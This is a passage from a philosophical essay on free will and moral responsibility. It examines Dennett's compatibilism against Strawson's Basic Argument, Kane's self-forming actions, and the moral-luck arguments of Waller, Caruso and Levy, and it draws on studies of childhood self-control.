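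Dennett asks whether any coherent position could rule luck out of life. None could, but Waller doesn't need to rule it out. He can accept that luck will always affect who keeps promises and propose only that we stop blaming people for the results.

### The driving age

Dennett points out that most American states forbid anyone under sixteen to drive, deliberately ignoring the fact that some fifteen-year-olds would drive better than many adults. He calls the rule arbitrary but fair. He says the same of baseball, where a ball hit 350 feet may be a home run and one hit 348 feet an ordinary fly ball. The people likely to play have agreed on this boundary, which doesn't exist in nature, and they can change it. He thinks that "morally responsible" marks a similar boundary, which societies draw because they need to know whose promises they can rely on.

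The comparison explains how a sharp line can be reasonable even when people just on either side of it differ little, but it is less useful for deciding who is to blame for a particular act. If a seventeen-year-old driver hits a cyclist, a court considers whether her brakes failed or she fainted at the wheel. Her licence makes her someone whose driving can be judged, but it doesn't establish that she is to blame for the collision.

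Dennett thinks it is reasonable to ask whether someone's self-control was impaired or overwhelmed on the occasion, so Waller exaggerates when he says that no inquiries are permitted on the plateau. But these inquiries have a limit. The court will not ask why the driver is a little less attentive than her sister, and Waller wants to ask that kind of question about Ann.

Waller also denies that people have agreed to the rules. Someone who dislikes football can take up backgammon, but the only way to leave the practice of holding people responsible is to become a hermit. He thinks Dennett has shown at most that the practice is "fair enough". Most people are uncomfortable about benefiting from an arrangement that treats others a little unfairly, he says, so they persuade themselves that it is entirely fair, most easily by not looking closely at why people behave differently. Waller admits that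 he has no complete alternative.

The driving age seems to show that a rule can be "fair enough." A rule that ignores real differences between people may be justified by what it makes possible, even though it burdens some of them more than others. How much unfairness is tolerable depends on how heavy those burdens are. A capable fifteen-year-old has to wait a few months, and Ann has to put up with an annoyed friend. The same argument would be much weaker if the penalty for thinking too briefly were ten years in prison.

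### Could Ann have used her ability that evening?

Plum, a murderer in one of Pereboom's thought experiments about manipulation, has the general ability to refrain from killing. Pereboom grants that this is the ability Dennett describes, but asks whether Plum could have exercised it on this particular occasion. He suspects that many people will say no, and will also say that Plum therefore does not deserve blame.

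Dennett replies, "We can ask, but we shouldn't." He takes Pereboom to be asking what Plum could have done with every atom in the universe exactly where it was. He thinks that, as with Austin's missed putt, we would learn nothing about the person's competence or character from the answer.

He is right about competence and character. Someone deciding whether to rely on Ann's next promise should find out what she usually does, and a perfect replay of one evening wouldn't help. But her friend is complaining about a promise Ann has already broken. Whether Ann could have kept it seems relevant to that complaint, even if knowing the answer wouldn't help anyone predict what she will do.

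In *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke explains more clearly what Pereboom's question adds. He discusses the compatibilist Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities. A person has the *narrow* ability to play the guitar if she has the skill and is in a fit state to use it, which she isn't if she is asleep or her fingers are broken. She has the *wide* ability if her surroundings also allow her to play. She lacks it if the only guitar is locked in a cupboard, or if a bully will tackle her when she reaches for it.

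Ann had both kinds of ability to think for longer, since she was awake and intelligent and nobody was hurrying her. Clarke advises incompatibilists to admit that determinism would not change this, and to say instead that if determinism is true, it is never *up to* people whether they exercise their abilities. To refute them, a compatibilist must show more than that people have skills, the physical capacity to use them, and opportunities to do so.

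A common definition of general ability leaves the same thing out. Cyr and Swenson, in *Moral Responsibility without General Ability*, give it roughly as follows, where S is a person and A an action:

*S has the general ability to do A if and only if, in a suitable proportion of circumstances, S would do A if S chose or tried to.*

Ann passes this test because, in most circumstances, she would succeed if she tried to think a matter through. But she didn't try, and the definition does not settle whether she could have. We might apply the test again and ask whether she would have tried if she had chosen to, but then we can doubt whether she could have made that choice.

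Cyr and Swenson themselves argue that responsibility doesn't require a general ability to do otherwise. In one of their examples, a golfer called Andrew lacks the general ability to make a hole-in-one, as every golfer does. But heavy rain has made one green sink, so it slopes down to the hole from every side. Andrew sees that he will get a hole-in-one if he tries, but he is far ahead of his opponent and wants a close game, so he aims for the rough. He seems responsible for not making the hole-in-one, although on almost any other day he could not have made it. Cyr and Swenson suggest that responsibility may require only an opportunity to act otherwise, or no ability to act otherwise at all.

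If they are right, Dennett gives too much weight to a person's record on other occasions and too little to the details of this one. But Andrew's case doesn't require anyone to replay the universe. He seems responsible because he had a chance, knew he had it and would have succeeded if he had taken it. Dennett could ask whether the same was true of Ann. She had time to think, she presumably knew that she had made a promise, and nothing would have stopped her thinking about it for another five minutes. These are facts about that evening, and they would remain true under determinism.

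They still don't show that using her ability was up to her in Clarke's sense. Dennett's argument that blame doesn't require this is stronger than his claim that nobody should ask about it. The question makes sense, and people who ask it have understood his account of ability.

### Influences that people do not notice

The coin flip in Ann's brain is imaginary, but psychologists have looked for real causes that tip people's choices without their knowledge. The American philosopher John Doris begins *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* with the order of names on a ballot paper. Candidates at the top may gain several percentage points, although hardly anyone would give that order as a reason for their vote. Suppose a candidate wins 530 of 1,000 votes when her name comes first, and would have won 500 if it had come second. At least thirty people voted for her because of where her name was, but nobody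 can tell who they are.

Doris calls a cause of this kind a *defeater*. It helps cause a person's action, but she would not accept it as a reason for that action if she knew about it. Perhaps Ann stopped thinking because an advertisement for sun cream had just come on the radio. A sceptic can argue that a defeater undermines responsibility, and that nobody can rule one out in any particular case. Because blame can do harm, the sceptic's argument continues, people should be confident that it is deserved before they impose it, but they can never be confident of this.

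In a 2012 experiment that Doris uses, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 160 people to mark on a form how far they agreed with various moral statements. A trick clipboard then replaced some statements with their opposites, so that the form showed people holding views they had just rejected. When the experimenters asked them to explain their answers, only about a third noticed the switches. Many of the others argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

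Other findings are less secure. Melissa Bateson and colleagues reported in 2006 that users of a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box in weeks when the picture above it showed eyes rather than flowers. But in 2017 Stephanie Northover and colleagues pooled experiments on such pictures and found that the pictures did not make people more generous.

Doris acknowledges that researchers have failed to reproduce many famous results in social psychology. He says his argument does not depend on any one of them, because if the ballot effect turned out to be false, he could replace it with another example. He also thinks small effects matter. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between taking aspirin regularly and avoiding a heart attack is only 0.02, yet aspirin saves some lives. Many small influences could add up. His defence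 is reasonable as long as enough of the other examples survive, but several come from the same field and may share its weaknesses.

Doris avoids scepticism by giving up the requirement that responsible people know why they act. He holds people responsible when what they do expresses their values, even if they don't realise it does. If Ann cares more about her own pleasure than about her friends, she can be responsible for going to the beach even if she believes she lost track of the date.

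In a 2018 commentary on Doris's book, Enoch Lambert and Dennett welcome much of this but doubt that what they call "goofy influences" pose much of a threat to our self-knowledge. They point out that psychologists look for surprising effects, and that nobody runs an experiment to check whether people prefer $1,000 to a pin prick. If trivial influences were everywhere and powerful, we could not predict one another as well as we do. Drivers anticipate what other drivers will do without knowing which billboards those drivers have just passed. Lambert and Dennett add that some influences are less silly than they look. People might take a picture of eyes as a hint that someone is watching, and Lambert and Dennett bet that a picture of bicycles would have no such effect.

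Lambert and Dennett also ask about the people who noticed the switched answers. One of these people might sensibly decide to be more careful about her moral opinions, but she would have no reason to think she doesn't know what they are. Lambert and Dennett want researchers to find out whether some people resist such influences better than others, and like the idea of teaching the results in schools. If people can learn to resist, that would fit Dennett's view that self-control grows with practice.

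This is a good defence of people's general competence, but a weaker defence of blaming someone for a single choice. Drivers can be predictable on the whole even if a billboard sometimes distracts one of them at the wrong moment. Neil Levy, in another commentary on the book, comes closer to answering this worry when he notes that the order of names mainly affects voters who know little about the candidates or hardly prefer one to another. If promises work the same way, the sun-cream advertisement could have tipped Ann's choice only if the promise and the beach already mattered about equally to her. Her friend could fairly resent that near-indifference, regardless of the advertisement. The friend would have less reason for resentment if the advertisement would have sent Barbara to the beach as well.

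## Can responsibility start from none?

If Ann hardly cared whether she kept her promise, her friend has reason to resent it. But Ann probably never decided to care so little, and if she did, something else about her led her to that decision. The British philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that anyone who keeps asking what led to such decisions must conclude that nobody is truly responsible for anything. He calls this the Basic Argument. It particularly threatens Dennett's view, because he accepts that a newborn is responsible for nothing and holds that the adult she becomes is responsible for a great deal.

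### The Basic Argument

Strawson gives several versions. The most careful runs roughly like this:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she wants and values.
2. So to be truly responsible for the act, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and brought it about.
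4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some values or preferences to guide it.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must be truly responsible for those values too, so she must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones.
6. This would require her to complete an endless series of choices, which nobody can do.
7. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson thinks the first step is beyond dispute. The brother stayed at home because he preferred comfort to effort, and a man with other preferences would have gone to the hospital. The third step requires a choice because people can change themselves by accident. If the brother had climbed a ladder, fallen and hit his head, and this had made him lazy, he would have helped to cause his own laziness without being to blame for it. The fourth step rules out choosing a character from nothing. Someone with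 no preferences would have no reason to become generous rather than mean, and would deserve no credit for whichever he became.

Strawson's argument also applies to the brother who reformed in his twenties. Strawson agrees that people can change themselves, although he thinks North Americans tend to exaggerate how much. But how the brother tried to change, and how far he succeeded, depended on what he was already like. His friend's complaint hurt him because he wanted people to like him. If he had taught himself to want that, an earlier trait must have led him to do so. If we keep tracing these causes back, we reach his first attempt to shape his own character, which resulted from genes and experiences he had not chosen.

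Random events would not make a person responsible, because he would not be responsible for those events either. The Basic Argument therefore doesn't depend on determinism, unlike van Inwagen's Consequence Argument.

Strawson's "true" responsibility is the kind that would make sense of the idea that God could justly send some people to eternal torment and others to eternal bliss. People can believe in this kind of responsibility without believing in heaven or hell, and he points out that many atheists have. Philosophers usually call it *ultimate responsibility*, meaning responsibility for an act and for everything in oneself that led to it, however far back. Strawson reports that the argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. Many of his colleagues have been less impressed. Those who reject the argument usually deny its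 second step, that a person must be responsible for her character to be responsible for what she does.

### Kane's self-forming actions

Robert Kane, an American libertarian, accepts the second step but thinks people can meet its demand. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* (2009), he describes a young man on trial for beating a robbery victim to death. People in the courtroom are angry with the young man at first. As they hear how his parents neglected and abused him, they direct some of their anger at the parents, but they still wonder whether he played any part in becoming so cruel. Kane thinks the answer depends on whether the young man's genes and upbringing entirely determined what he became.

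Kane defines ultimate responsibility a little differently from Strawson. A person has it for an action only if they are at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive of that action. If the young man's character was enough to produce the attack, he is ultimately responsible for the attack only if he helped to form that character by earlier voluntary acts. Those acts may have had sufficient causes too, and Kane sees that this leads to an infinite regress. He concludes that some acts in a responsible person's life must have had no sufficient cause or motive, and he calls these *self-forming actions*.

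Kane's favourite example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants to get to the meeting but thinks she ought to stop and help. As Lemos explains, Kane suggests that she is making two efforts at once, one to go on and one to stop, and that two networks in her brain carry them out. The conflict between the networks magnifies tiny undetermined events in her neurons until her choice is undetermined. Whichever choice she makes, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do. Kane compares her with an assassin whose arm might or might not twitch as he fires. If he hits his target, he is responsible for the killing, even though it was undetermined whether he would.

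If the businesswoman stops, she becomes more inclined to help in future. One day she may go to a stranger's aid without thinking, because her character leaves her no alternative. Kane would still call that act free, since she formed the character herself. According to Campbell (2017), in *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism*, Kane agrees with Dennett that Martin Luther could be responsible for a stand he could not help taking, but only if Luther had made himself that kind of man through earlier undetermined choices.

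Strawson asks why the businesswoman isn't merely lucky, since her ambition, her conscience and the strength of both efforts came from the character she already had, and an undetermined event settled the rest. Kane can answer that he never required her to create her ambition or her conscience, only to settle the conflict between them, which she did by her own effort. His kind of ultimate responsibility is easier to attain than Strawson's because it can be partial. But he still has to explain how the first self-forming action gives any responsibility to someone who had none before. Philosophers are still working on the problem of luck, and Fiorello (2025) tries to solve it in a doctoral thesis building on Kane's theory.

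### The lottery and the radio link

Dennett doubts that a choice needs genuine chance. He thinks a deterministic process that only looks random would serve Kane's purposes just as well. He compares this to a lottery, which is equally fair whether the organisers draw the winning ticket before or after they sell the tickets, because each buyer has the same chance either way. In *Elbow Room*, Dennett suggests that if determinism is true, it is as if all the draws in a person's life took place long ago, and she received the results in sealed envelopes as she needed them. If the businesswoman's brain needs something like a coin flip to settle a hard choice, it is difficult to see why she should care whether the flip happens during the choice or happened long before it.

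Kane's definition gives the businesswoman a reason to care whether the result was fixed before her birth. If it was, it would be part of a sufficient cause of her choice, and she would not be responsible for any of that cause. If nothing settles the matter until she is struggling with it, no such cause exists. Fairness is therefore the wrong test, because a lottery can be fair to people who have no influence on who wins. But this also creates a difficulty for Kane, because the winner of a lottery is not responsible for winning, even if the draw takes place after she buys her ticket. A later draw is not enough to make the businesswoman responsible for her choice.

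Kane added a further requirement when he corresponded with Dennett about a different example, from *Freedom Evolves*. Dennett had imagined someone whose undetermined neurons die. Doctors replace them with a device that gets its randomness from a piece of radium in a laboratory and sends the results to the brain by radio. Dennett thought Kane had no good reason to prefer neurons to radium. Kane replied that the source of indeterminacy must be "responsive to the dynamics within the agent's own will", or it would be making the decisions instead of the agent. A draw made before the businesswoman was born would fail that standard, since it could not respond to her efforts. Lemos adds that even a device in a laboratory would be acceptable if it responded to her efforts and reasoning as her own neurons had.

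Dennett answers that "randomness is just randomness", wherever it comes from. Lemos replies, as he did about Ann, that either choice would come from the person's own effort. But if the businesswoman's effort and reasons make the choice hers, a woman in a deterministic world could have those too. The indeterminacy only ensures that nothing else had already settled her choice. That matters to someone who already accepts the second step of the Basic Argument, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept that step.

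Dennett's other objection is practical. He wants a theory of free will to help decide who deserves punishment, and he imagines applying one to a hundred murderers. Sixty had terrible upbringings or neurological problems that excuse them, ten are borderline cases, and thirty had healthy brains and normal or exemplary childhoods. On Kane's theory, nobody could tell whether any of the thirty had ever performed a self-forming action. Kane replied that every theory has trouble identifying responsible people, but Dennett thinks his own has trouble only with the ten borderline cases.

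Dennett also argues that a distinction between self-forming and other actions is empty if no test could reveal it. Campbell thinks this depends on highly controversial assumptions. If Kane's theory is true, there may be a fact nobody can discover about which murderers are responsible. That would be a serious problem for courts, but it would not make the theory false.

Campbell develops a different worry from one of Dennett's examples. Dennett's wife asks him to drop off a package on his way to work, and he says at once that he can't, because he would be late for a student. His promise to the student, the traffic and his duty to help his wife all affect his answer, although he thinks about hardly any of them. Campbell argues that such snap decisions may well be undetermined too, and may meet Kane's conditions for self-forming actions. If so, people could be forming their characters much of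 the time without noticing, and without the control over self-formation that Kane wanted them to have.

### The argument that there are no mammals

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett tries to show that no special starting point is necessary. He adapts an argument that the philosopher David Sanford published in 1975:

1. The mother of any mammal is herself a mammal.
2. The number of mammals that have ever lived cannot be infinite.
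3. But by the first premise, even one mammal would need an infinite line of mammal mothers. So there have never been any mammals.

The conclusion is obviously false, and the error is in the first premise. As Dennett pointed out to Pereboom, mammals descended from reptiles without a sharp break between any mother and her young, so biologists would waste their time looking for the first mammal.

Dennett says the same about choices. A person's choice is up to her because the recent choices that led to it were up to her, and so on, "not to infinity, but far enough back" for there to be a self that makes them. The brother's decisions at thirty came from ones he made at twenty-five, which came from others at twenty. At twelve his choices were less fully his own, and at two they were hardly his at all. On this view he became responsible as gradually as he learned to speak, and there was no first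 responsible act.

Dennett presents this as an answer to the Consequence Argument. Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, objects that he has chosen the wrong target. The argument about mammals is a form of the *sorites* paradox, in which many small, plausible steps lead to an absurd result. For example, taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain should be a heap. The Consequence Argument has no such series. If determinism is true, today's choice follows directly from the remote past and the laws of nature, and Dennett grants that the remote past is not up to us.

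Gustafsson thinks the comparison may work against the Basic Argument, which does go back one step at a time. Dennett often used it that way, including against an earlier version by the philosopher Paul Edwards in *Elbow Room* and against Strawson's own in 2013. His reply to Strawson would be that a responsible choice can come from a character that the person was slightly less responsible for, just as a mammal can have a slightly less mammalian mother.

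But being responsible may depend on the past in a way that being a mammal does not. An animal is a mammal because of its own features, such as having hair and feeding its young on milk. Its mother explains how it came to have those features, but she isn't what makes it a mammal. If the second step of the Basic Argument is right, a person can get responsibility only from responsibility she already had.

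### Two ways of growing from zero

Suppose we could measure a girl's competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and she started at 0 at birth and gained 5 points a year. She would have 50 points at ten and 100 at twenty. No single birthday would make her competent, but nobody would find it mysterious that she became competent after starting with none.

Now suppose that her responsibility can grow only in proportion to the responsibility she already has. We can be generous and let it double every year. If R₀ is her responsibility at birth, her responsibility at age *n* is:

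Rₙ = R₀ × 2ⁿ

By the time she is twenty, her original responsibility will have been multiplied by more than a million. If it was zero, it will still be zero, but if she had started with just one ten-thousandth of a point, she would have more than 100.

| Age | Competence, gaining 5 points a year | Responsibility, doubling from 0 | Responsibility, doubling from 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
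| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 105 |

The numbers are arbitrary, but no rate of growth, however gradual, would help someone who starts with no responsibility and can get it only from earlier responsibility. The girl can become responsible only if responsibility can also come from something else. Dennett thinks it comes from competence, so she becomes responsible as she becomes able to understand reasons and control herself, even though she wasn't responsible for acquiring those abilities. Kane thinks the first ten-thousandth of a point must come from an undetermined choice, and Strawson thinks nothing could supply it.

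The argument about mammals is therefore a good answer to anyone who insists that Dennett identify the girl's first responsible moment. She need not have had one, just as there was no first mammal. But the argument does not sufficiently answer someone who demands ultimate responsibility. That person thinks responsibility at each stage depends on responsibility at the stage before, so someone who starts with none can never gain any, whereas Dennett's comparison assumes that responsibility can build up gradually from none.

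### Can a condition be impossible to meet?

Dennett dismisses ultimate responsibility mainly because he thinks it makes no sense. In his review of Harris's book, he says that such responsibility would require a person to be *causa sui*, the cause of herself, as some people believe God is. He calls this "nonsense" and says that lacking ultimate responsibility is "not a moral blemish".

Strawson agrees that nobody could be *causa sui*. He quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, who compared the idea to Baron Münchhausen's pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. But Strawson denies that this makes the condition meaningless or irrelevant. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, he compares ultimate responsibility with a round square, which would need four equal straight sides and every point on its edge the same distance from its centre. We know there are no round squares because we understand what one would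 have to be. Similarly, he thinks, we can understand what ultimate responsibility would require and see that nobody has it. Pointing out that the requirement is impossible to satisfy does not make anyone responsible.

The New Atlantis' *How Can I Possibly Be Free?* argues that demanding complete self-causation would empty freedom of its content. It is hard to see what a person would gain by choosing her first values with nothing to guide her. That is a good reason not to want such a power, but Strawson claims only that true responsibility would require it, not that it would be worth having.

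Still, when a condition turns out to be impossible to meet, someone may have stated it wrongly. Dennett relied on this when he argued that a driver can control a car without controlling everything her control depends on. His argument works because everybody already knows that drivers control cars. Similarly, everybody already knows that mammals exist, so they can be sure that Sanford's proof that there are none has a false premise. To reject the Basic Argument in the same way, people would have to be surer that adults are truly responsible than they are of Strawson's second step. Most people feel sure that adults are responsible, but it is less clear that they mean the kind of responsibility that could justify hell.

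Strawson thinks most of us have a vague sense of being answerable for our characters, even though we do not remember choosing them. Few people go as far as John Patten, a former British education minister, whom Strawson quotes as saying that, while growing up, "each individual chooses whether to be good or bad". Kant also held that people must make themselves good or evil, since otherwise nobody could hold them responsible for what they are.

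Yet *The Bounds of Freedom* describes an equally deep tendency to think that the origins of a person's character don't matter. Someone arrives at a shop to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note and finds a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps. It seems obvious to her that what she does next is entirely up to her, and learning where her character came from would not weaken that feeling. Strawson thinks the feeling is mistaken, but it makes his second step harder to support by appealing to what people ordinarily believe. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense seems both to support and to contradict the requirement of self-creation, and that the Basic Argument is unpersuasive as well as unsound.

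Strawson also concedes that there is an important sense in which people can rightly be held fully responsible for their actions without having made themselves, and that compatibilists have described it well. He denies only that this kind of responsibility could make it just, without qualification, to punish or reward people. He writes "We may have reached the end of argument" about an imagined opponent who insists that it could.

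Dennett still has to show that competence can make blame deserved as well as useful, even though nobody deserves credit for becoming competent. Kane has to show that undetermined choices of the right kind happen in human brains, and that they add something to a person's responsibility beyond what her reasons and efforts already give her. Strawson has to show that his second step applies to the blame people actually give one another, and not only to the kind that would justify eternal punishment. When the sister reproaches her brother for leaving their father at the hospital, she may mean only that he knew he should go and was able to. In that case, she can still reproach him while accepting that he did not make himself. But if she also means that he alone is to blame for being a man who lets people down, Strawson has given her a good reason to take that part back.

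## Do unequal starts undermine responsibility?

Strawson's argument applies equally to everybody, since nobody chose their initial character. But some people start out better off than others. One child has patient parents and an even temper, and another has neither. Someone who thinks Strawson sets too high a standard for responsibility may still think it unfair to blame these two in the same way when they grow up.

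The philosopher Thomas Nagel examined this kind of unfairness in "Moral Luck" (1979). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains the problem by starting from the *control principle*, the idea that we can assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. In practice we often ignore this principle. Suppose two drivers speed down the same road at night. One hits a bump and kills a pedestrian, while the other gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver more, although the only difference between them is a bump that neither knew about.

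Luck also affects what sort of person someone is. Caruso invokes this "constitutive luck" against Dennett, and for Nagel it covers a person's "inclinations, capacities, and temperament". The brother's inborn restlessness and his sister's patience are examples. Nagel thought that if we set aside everything about an act that depends on luck, genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

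### The marathon

In 2017 Dennett wrote that "constitutive luck" sounds like an important concept but that he could not get it to make enough sense to worry about. His reasons go back to a footrace in *Elbow Room*, which Hill describes in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?* Runners born in January start one yard ahead of those born in February, who start one yard ahead of those born in March, and so on, so runners born in December start 11 yards behind those born in January. This would be grossly unfair in a hundred-yard dash but would hardly matter in a marathon. A marathon is 46,145 yards long, and someone who finishes in three hours covers 11 yards in less than three seconds.

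Dennett also thought that small bits of good and bad luck tend to even out in the long run. A runner who starts ahead may get a stone in her shoe, and one who starts behind may find a good pacemaker. Suppose each runner has a hundred such bits of luck, each equally likely to gain or lose her a yard. The gains and losses will rarely cancel exactly, but about two runners in three will finish within ten yards or so of where they would have been without them.

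Dennett's marathon analogy works only if one good break does not make the next more likely. If the January runner's 11-yard lead grew by a fifth every mile, a longer race would be less fair than a short one. By the end of the marathon, the lead would be more than 1,200 yards, or about five minutes for a three-hour runner.

Waller (2011) thinks lives are often like this. In *The Basic Argument against Moral Responsibility*, he uses Alfred Mele's example of Betty, a six-year-old who is afraid of the basement. She decides that the fear is babyish and cures herself by going down there until it stops. Waller gives her a twin brother, Benji, who also wants to be rid of the fear but is slightly less confident, because his careful plan to reach the cookie jar by standing on a chair once ended badly. He decides to wait until he is older.

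Betty's success makes her more willing to try other things, and Benji's failure makes him less willing. Twenty years later, both have grown up with the racist values of their society and have come to question them. Betty works at changing herself and becomes a civil rights campaigner. Benji knows that his racism is wrong, but he has never managed to quit smoking, and he concludes that he can't change. Waller agrees that both twins chose freely and that Betty made much of her own character. But he denies that she deserves credit or that Benji deserves blame, since she could do so much only because she started with a little more.

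Waller's twins are hypothetical, so they show only that a small difference could grow this large. Tom Clark, who hosted the 2012 debate between Dennett and Waller, gives a reason to expect this to happen in real life (Clark and colleagues). He points out that everyone in sport begins the season with no points, whereas life never resets to zero, so people carry their early gains and losses into every later contest.

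### Ninety-nine per cent

Waller had called it absurd to suppose that luck averages out. Dennett replied in his review of Waller's book. Suppose that in a population of 300 million, good or bad luck compounds for 3 million people, as it did for the twins. Suppose also that among everyone else, as many deprived childhoods lead to happy outcomes as not, and equally many privileged childhoods end badly. Luck would then average out for 99% of the population, and Waller could still fill a book with true stories about the other 1%.

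Dennett used these figures to show that examples, however many, cannot refute a claim about averages, and he was right. He did not claim that the figures were real, but he thought something like them could be true, because societies work to make it true. When a child is growing up wild, parents and teachers step in. He suggested that the Boy Scouts had probably kept millions of boys out of crime, and that even soap operas had made naive girls more streetwise. He thought blame helps too, because parents who know that society will hold their children responsible as adults have a strong reason to bring them up well.

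Using blame in this way helps only children whose parents respond to the threat. A boy whose parents are drunk or indifferent gets no benefit from it, and at twenty-five he receives the punishment that was supposed to frighten them into looking after him.

It also doesn't help him that luck has averaged out for most other people. Suppose that half of Dennett's 3 million had runaway bad luck, and that 600,000 of the country's million prisoners come from this group. Then 40% of the very unlucky are in prison, compared with about 0.13% of everybody else. Most of the people being punished would be very unlucky, even though luck had averaged out for 99% of the population.

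My numbers would be no better as evidence than Dennett's, but he and Caruso agree about the general pattern. In Dennett and Caruso, Caruso says that lifetimes of trauma, poverty and social disadvantage fill the prisons. Dennett grants that prisons are "well-stocked" with people who never found a way to maturity and self-control, but adds that other people are in prison too. A national average can't help a judge decide which kind of person is on trial. In his 2017 reply, Dennett accepted that poverty, abuse and other hardships should affect our decisions about who is blameworthy. This concession is sensible, but in making it he stops relying on luck to even out.

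### What happens to children who start behind

Whether luck averages out is an empirical question. In a passage from the 2018 debate quoted by Why Evolution Is True, Caruso says flatly that it does not. Dennett had picked month of birth as an obviously trivial advantage, but it matters in professional ice hockey, which Hill reports is one of Caruso's examples. Players in the National Hockey League are more likely to have birthdays in January, February or March, because Canadian youth leagues group children by calendar year. A boy born in January may be eleven months older than a teammate. He plays better, so he gets more ice time and better coaching, and the gap widens.

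Hill answers that few people can play professional hockey, so those who succeed need nearly everything to go their way. Dennett had written in *Elbow Room* that moral development is "not a race at all, with a single winner". He thought nearly everyone eventually develops moral competence, as nearly everyone learns to speak. This is a better argument than the marathon, but it makes a different assumption. It assumes that bad luck seldom keeps people below the level of competence needed for responsibility, not that luck averages out.

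A study of childhood self-control bears on both arguments. In *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety*, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2011) followed about 1,000 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Observers, parents, teachers and the children themselves reported on the children's self-control between ages 3 and 11. By age 32, 43% of those in the lowest fifth for self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% of those in the highest fifth. Differences in intelligence and social class did not explain the effect of self-control. In a second group of about 500 pairs of siblings, the sibling with less self-control did worse, although both grew up in the same family.

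If luck evened out for all but 1% of people, those two conviction rates should have been nearly equal. Outcomes also improved step by step as self-control increased, so the disadvantage was not confined to a few disastrous childhoods. But 57% of the children who started with the least self-control had no conviction by age 32, and those whose self-control improved as they grew up did better than their early scores suggested. These findings count against the claim that luck averages out, but they fit Dennett's view that most people who start badly can still become competent adults.

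Other research has found weaker effects. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) compared how long children waited at age four with how well they did at school at fifteen. Among children whose mothers had no college degree, the link was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by two thirds once they controlled for family background, home environment and early ability. So a child's patience may matter less than people had thought, and the home may matter more. This makes little difference to the argument about luck, because a four-year-old hasn't chosen their patience or their home.

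There is better evidence that adults can help a child catch up. In Montreal in the 1980s, researchers randomly selected some disruptive young boys for training in social skills and self-control. Yann Algan and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Childhood Social Skills and Self-Control Training on Economic and Noneconomic Outcomes*, found that the trained boys committed less crime as young adults and later earned about 20% more a year than the untrained boys. This gives Dennett a strong example of a society correcting for a bad start, but the boys who improved received their training by chance.

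### Levy's argument

Neil Levy thinks that the same is true of everyone who overcomes a bad start. His argument, which he calls the *Luck Pincer*, does not depend on averages. Even if rich and poor childhoods produced exactly the same number of criminals, he would say that each criminal's conduct was a matter of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument like this:

1. Every morally significant act is subject to constitutive luck, present luck or both.
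2. Each kind of luck removes responsibility.
3. So nobody is responsible for any morally significant act.

*Present luck* is luck at or near the time of acting, such as a person's mood, what happens to cross her mind, or whether her attention wanders at the wrong moment.

Levy holds that an event is lucky for someone only if it matters to her and she lacks direct control over it, meaning that there is no simple action she knows would probably bring it about. It must also meet one of two further conditions. Luck is *chancy* if the event would not have happened in many situations only slightly different from the actual one. Winning a lottery is chancy, since the balls could easily have fallen differently. *Non-chancy* luck applies to traits that vary among people, and requires that enough people lack the trait. A genius is lucky in this sense, but someone who is merely cleverer than a dog is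 not, because almost everybody is.

Compatibilists who think a person's history matters often say that people become responsible for their characters by gradually taking them over, as the brother seems to have done in his twenties. Levy replies, in an argument Caruso borrowed, that more luck cannot undo luck. If the friend's complaint moved the brother because he already wanted people to like him, that was constitutive luck, and if she happened to catch him in a thoughtful mood, that was present luck.

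Caruso combines this with a principle of fairness, which Hill quotes, that people do not deserve different treatment unless some difference between them makes them deserve it. Caruso holds that a difference due to luck never does. Waller reaches a similar conclusion with two employees, Karen and Louise, who both hate racism and see their supervisor about to make a racist hiring decision. Karen objects at some risk to her career, and Louise keeps quiet. Waller can think of only four explanations for why they acted differently: chance, a miracle, a difference in their situations, or a difference in their characters that neither of them ultimately controlled. He thinks none of these makes it fair to treat Louise worse. As with Ann and Barbara, though, explaining why Louise did worse than Karen does not by itself excuse her.

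Caruso also asks Dennett to imagine growing up in a war in which a boy of thirteen must join one side or the other and kill, or watch soldiers massacre his family. Caruso thinks most people would become killers there. Dennett agrees that he might have become one through no fault of his own, but complains in Dennett and Caruso that this "imagination game" has few stable rules, since one could equally say that Caruso might have been a starfish. The starfish comparison is a distraction, because a human child could easily have had worse neighbours, and everybody understands what that would have been like. Dennett's better point is that he would excuse the boy soldier too, and that this does not commit him to excusing people who had a real chance to learn better.

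### Is every act lucky?

Several philosophers have looked for acts that are not lucky by Levy's own definition. Hartman offers the case of Jane, who grew up in a family of thieves, approves of how they raised her, and steals an unguarded wallet. She has direct control over the theft, since she only has to reach out and take it. Levy accepts this but says she is still not responsible, because her unlucky upbringing settled what she would do.

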